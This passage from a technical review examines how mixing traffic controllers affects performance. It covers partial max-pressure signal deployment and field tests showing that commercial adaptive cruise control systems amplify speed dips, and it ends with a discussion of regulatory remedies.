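None of the work described here gives neighbouring junctions separately trained policies, and studies that do are hard to find. The nearest evidence comes from max-pressure control, a rule that engineers wrote. A max-pressure signal gives green to the movements whose queues are longest compared with the queues on the roads they lead into. Cities can seldom afford to install it everywhere, so researchers have studied networks where some junctions use it and the rest keep their old timings.

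*A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* (2026) reports simulations of a real network with 33 junctions. Max-pressure control cut total travel time by 8.2% when installed at all 33 junctions, 10.39% at eight well-chosen ones, and 11.35%, the largest reduction, at 20. The junctions with the longest queues or delays were not always the best choices. *Two-layer adaptive signal control framework for large-scale dynamically-congested networks* (2022) also found that max-pressure control at selected junctions worked better than full installation when demand was moderate, though the pattern changed when demand was high.

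A mixture can therefore outperform a uniform network. But the researchers searched for good positions knowing how the other junctions would behave, so these mixtures are closer to a jointly planned system than to a combination of separately developed controllers. A city that added controllers wherever its budget allowed might not get the same benefit.

*Large-Scale Mixed-Traffic and Intersection Control using Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) simulated a network of 14 junctions in Colorado Springs, where self-driving vehicles with a learned policy regulated traffic at some junctions and signals controlled the others. Of the five mixtures tested, the one with six junctions without signals and eight with signals performed poorly. The paper suggests that the street layout, the vehicles' routes and the choice of junctions may be responsible, so the result isn't clear evidence that the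 two kinds of control interfered with each other.

Real signal systems are more varied than the learned ones. *The Real Deal* (2022) describes three levels of control. A traffic management centre sets policy, a master controller in the street coordinates several junctions, and a local controller runs each junction. Some local controllers are old, and junctions differ in what they can detect. The NTCIP 1202 standard defines common data formats for signal controllers, but agencies still report that poor connections lose or delay messages. A shared format doesn't determine when each junction's signals should turn green. If two authorities run adjoining junctions and each counts only its own queues, either can improve its figures by sending cars on to the other sooner.

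### How a small dip in speed grows

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) holds the speed a driver has chosen but slows down to keep its distance from the car in front. Most systems aim for a constant time gap, so the distance grows with speed. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, approximate the rule as

acceleration = k₁ · (s − η − T · v) + k₂ · (v_ahead − v)

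Here s is the distance to the car in front, η is the distance the system keeps at a standstill, T is the time gap, and v and v_ahead are the two cars' speeds. The numbers k₁ and k₂ set how strongly the car responds to a wrong distance and to a difference in speed. Each maker chooses its own values and keeps them secret.

A line of cars is string stable if each car passes on a speed change no larger than the one it received. A car's gain is the change it passes on divided by the change it received. If five cars in a row each have a gain of 1.2, a 1 km/h dip in the speed of the car ahead of them grows to 1.2⁵, or about 2.5 km/h, at the last one. If one car has a gain of 1.2 and the next 0.8, the pair shrinks the same dip to 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 km/h.

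| Cars with a gain of 1.2 | Cars with a gain of 0.8 | Dip at the last car (km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 2.49 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.66 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.49 |
| 0 | 5 | 0.33 |

The order of the cars affects how much the cars in between slow down, but not how much the last car does. With two cars of each kind, the last car slows by 0.92 km/h in any order. If the two amplifying cars come first, the second of them slows by 1.44 km/h, but if the two kinds alternate, no car slows by more than 1.2 km/h. *L2 and L∞ stability analysis of heterogeneous traffic* (2016) therefore defines a strict and a weak form of string stability. The strict form requires every car to shrink the disturbance. The weak form, which suits mixed traffic better, allows some cars to enlarge it as long as the line as a whole does not.

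A car's gain also depends on how quickly the speed changes. *Information Flow Topology in Mixed Traffic* (2023) multiplies the gains of different kinds of vehicle at each frequency and counts the traffic as string stable only if the product never exceeds 1. Suppose car model A has a gain of 1.2 for slow changes and 0.8 for quick ones, and model B has the reverse. Two As amplify slow changes by a factor of 1.44, and two Bs do the same to quick changes. An A and a B together reduce both to 0.96 times their original size, so the mixed pair is stable although neither uniform pair is.

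In this model, the gain of a mixed pair at any frequency lies between the gains of the two uniform pairs, so mixing two ACC systems is never worse than using only the worse one. Two good Hanabi agents can fail together because each responds to the other. An ACC system responds only to the car in front, which does not respond to it, so the two cars have no private conventions to misread.

### Seven copies of one car

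Gunter and colleagues tested seven 2018 car models from two makers over more than 1,200 miles. In most tests, a single car followed a leader that changed speed on a fixed schedule, with dips of 6 to 20 mph. The researchers fitted the formula above, with an added sensor delay, to each car's behaviour at its shortest and longest following settings. All seven models were string unstable at both settings.

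The fitted numbers show how far they were from stability. Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux (2025), in *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*, give a general condition which, for this rule and without the delay, becomes

T · (k₁ · T + 2 · k₂) ≥ 2

Longer gaps and stronger responses both help meet the condition. For the 14 combinations of model and setting, its left side is between 0.3 and 0.9. Yet with these values, and ignoring the delay, each car settles smoothly enough behind a leader that holds a steady speed, so a maker that tested only this would see nothing wrong.

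To check the result, Gunter and colleagues put seven identical cars behind a self-driving leader at 50 mph, all on the shortest setting. The leader slowed by 6 mph. Each car braked harder than the one in front, and the last slowed by 25 mph. This took it below the system's minimum speed, which returned control to the driver. On average, the drop in speed grew by a factor of about 1.23 per car.

The fitted model understated the problem, predicting a dip of only 21 mph for the last car. It also showed large differences between car models. In simulated lines of identical cars, one SUV on its shortest setting lost its cruise control once the line was longer than four vehicles, while a hybrid hatchback kept its cruise control on in lines of up to 15.

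### Lines of cars from several makers

For *Platoon of SAE Level-2 Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2019), Knoop, Wang and colleagues drove seven cars from four makes for almost 500 km. According to Korbmacher and colleagues, lines of more than three or four cars became too unstable, with a risk of collisions when speeds varied.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a longer series of tests. Makridis, Mattas and colleagues (2020), in *openACC. An open database of car-following experiments*, describe the first three:

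- **Motorway, two or three cars.** A Hyundai and a Volvo followed a leader with a human driver.
- **Motorway, five cars.** The followers included models from Kia, Mitsubishi, Ford, Peugeot and Volkswagen, on their shortest settings.
- **Test track in Sweden, five cars.** A Tesla, a BMW, a Mercedes and an Audi followed another Audi, which slowed down and sped up on command.

The ACC systems amplified the leader's speed changes in both five-car tests, but human drivers in the same cars absorbed them in the motorway examples. Makridis and colleagues point out that attentive people can watch several cars ahead, while most ACC systems detect only the nearest. However, Korbmacher and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which small fluctuations in driving alone caused a traffic jam among 22 human drivers on a circular track.

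The largest test took place in Hungary in October 2019. Ciuffo, Mattas and colleagues (2021), in *Requiem on the positive effects of commercial adaptive cruise control*, used three Teslas, two Audis and one car each from Mercedes-Benz, Jaguar, BMW, Toyota and Mazda. On a nearly flat circular track, the ten cars followed a robot-driven leader at 30 or 40 km/h. The leader braked to a lower speed and accelerated again. The researchers repeated this with the cars in four different orders.

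| Time-gap setting | Dip from the first follower to the last | Loss of flow as the cars sped up again |
|---|---|---|
| Short | More than doubled | 407 cars an hour |
| Medium | About the same | 106 cars an hour |
| Long | Almost halved | 4 cars an hour |

The dips are medians over many runs, but the loss of flow for each setting comes from a single example in which the leader slowed from 40 to 20 km/h. The long setting damped the dip but used the most road. Before the leader braked, only the short setting roughly matched the flow of human drivers, about 2,000 cars an hour.

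On a second track with bends and slopes, the leader kept an almost constant speed, but the line of cars was unstable at every setting. In one run with short gaps, a change of slope slowed the first follower to 26 km/h and the last to almost 10 km/h. The slopes affected every car directly, and each car also reacted to the one in front, so the track's shape alone was enough to start a wave.

Ciuffo and colleagues then switched one or two cars in the middle of a short-gap line to the longest gap. The line became slightly more stable, especially near those cars, and lost much less flow when it accelerated. At the higher speeds, these mixed lines let more cars through after a slowdown than lines with all short or all long gaps.

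The car models also seemed to differ. The Toyota appeared to reduce dips in every condition, while the Mercedes and the Mazda seemed mainly responsible for the instability on the sloping track at the long setting. Ciuffo and colleagues warn that the cars' positions in the line could explain these differences. If the differences come from the cars themselves, replacing the Mazda with a second Toyota would help the traffic behind, and replacing the Toyota with a second Mazda would harm it. Which cars are present would then matter more than the number of makes.

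None of these tests compared a mixed line of cars with a uniform line of each model in it, as the Best Paths project did for power converters. They therefore show that mixed lines are often unstable, but not that mixing causes the instability. Results from the seven identical cars in the American test suggest that much of it comes from the individual models.

### Newer evidence

*Safety, Mobility, and Environmental Impacts of Driver-Assistance-Enabled Electric Vehicles* (2026) reanalysed the Joint Research Centre's data. Under ACC, electric cars had steadier speeds than combustion cars and over 85% fewer critical safety events. Ciuffo and colleagues had found no difference in string stability between electric and other cars. Both findings can hold, because a car may drive smoothly most of the time and still amplify a drop in speed. In *Investigating the car-following behavior of electric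 vehicles with one-pedal driving*, Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2026) ran new field experiments on one-pedal driving, in which an electric car brakes when the driver lifts off the accelerator. This setting might also change how a car follows the one ahead.

*Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics* (2026) simulated a uniform fleet whose controller imitated one commercial adaptive cruise control system. The fleet's speeds fluctuated more than those of human drivers, even when the average speeds were similar. According to the paper, this is partly because the system keeps a nearly fixed relation between speed and distance, and the figures may not apply to other products.

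Automatic control can also smooth traffic when most cars don't have it. Korbmacher and colleagues report that a single controlled car among 21 on a circular track, about 5% of the traffic, greatly reduced stop-and-go waves. In 2023, the CIRCLES project put 100 cars with automatic speed control on the road and tested a controller trained by reinforcement learning among them. It improved traffic flow and reduced these waves without retraining the surrounding drivers or installing anything in their cars.

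### A rule that each car could meet alone

Drivers who choose a short gap don't feel the dip in speed they enlarge, because it reaches only the cars behind them. They also have a reason to avoid longer gaps. On the Italian motorways, Makridis and colleagues had to use the shortest setting because other drivers kept cutting in. If every driver does the same, they all suffer from waves that start further ahead, so this is a social dilemma whichever makers' cars are involved. Makers have a similar incentive. Korbmacher and colleagues conclude that makers favour their own customers' comfort, which makes the systems respond slowly.

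Ciuffo and colleagues recommend that regulators require string stability, and suggest a minimum time gap as one way to achieve it. A string stability requirement would be unusually easy to apply to cars from different makers, because regulators could test each car by itself without seeing its code. If every model has a gain of at most 1 at all frequencies, the product of their gains is also at most 1, so any mixture of those models would be string stable in any order.

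Another remedy is for cars to send each other their speed and acceleration by radio. Korbmacher and colleagues describe an experiment in which four cars were string unstable with ordinary ACC but stable when they communicated. Rival makers would first have to agree on the messages, and many older cars would send none. A limit on gain needs no such agreement, but regulators would have to test it on slopes as well as flat ground. In Hungary, the long setting damped dips on the flat track but not on the hilly one.
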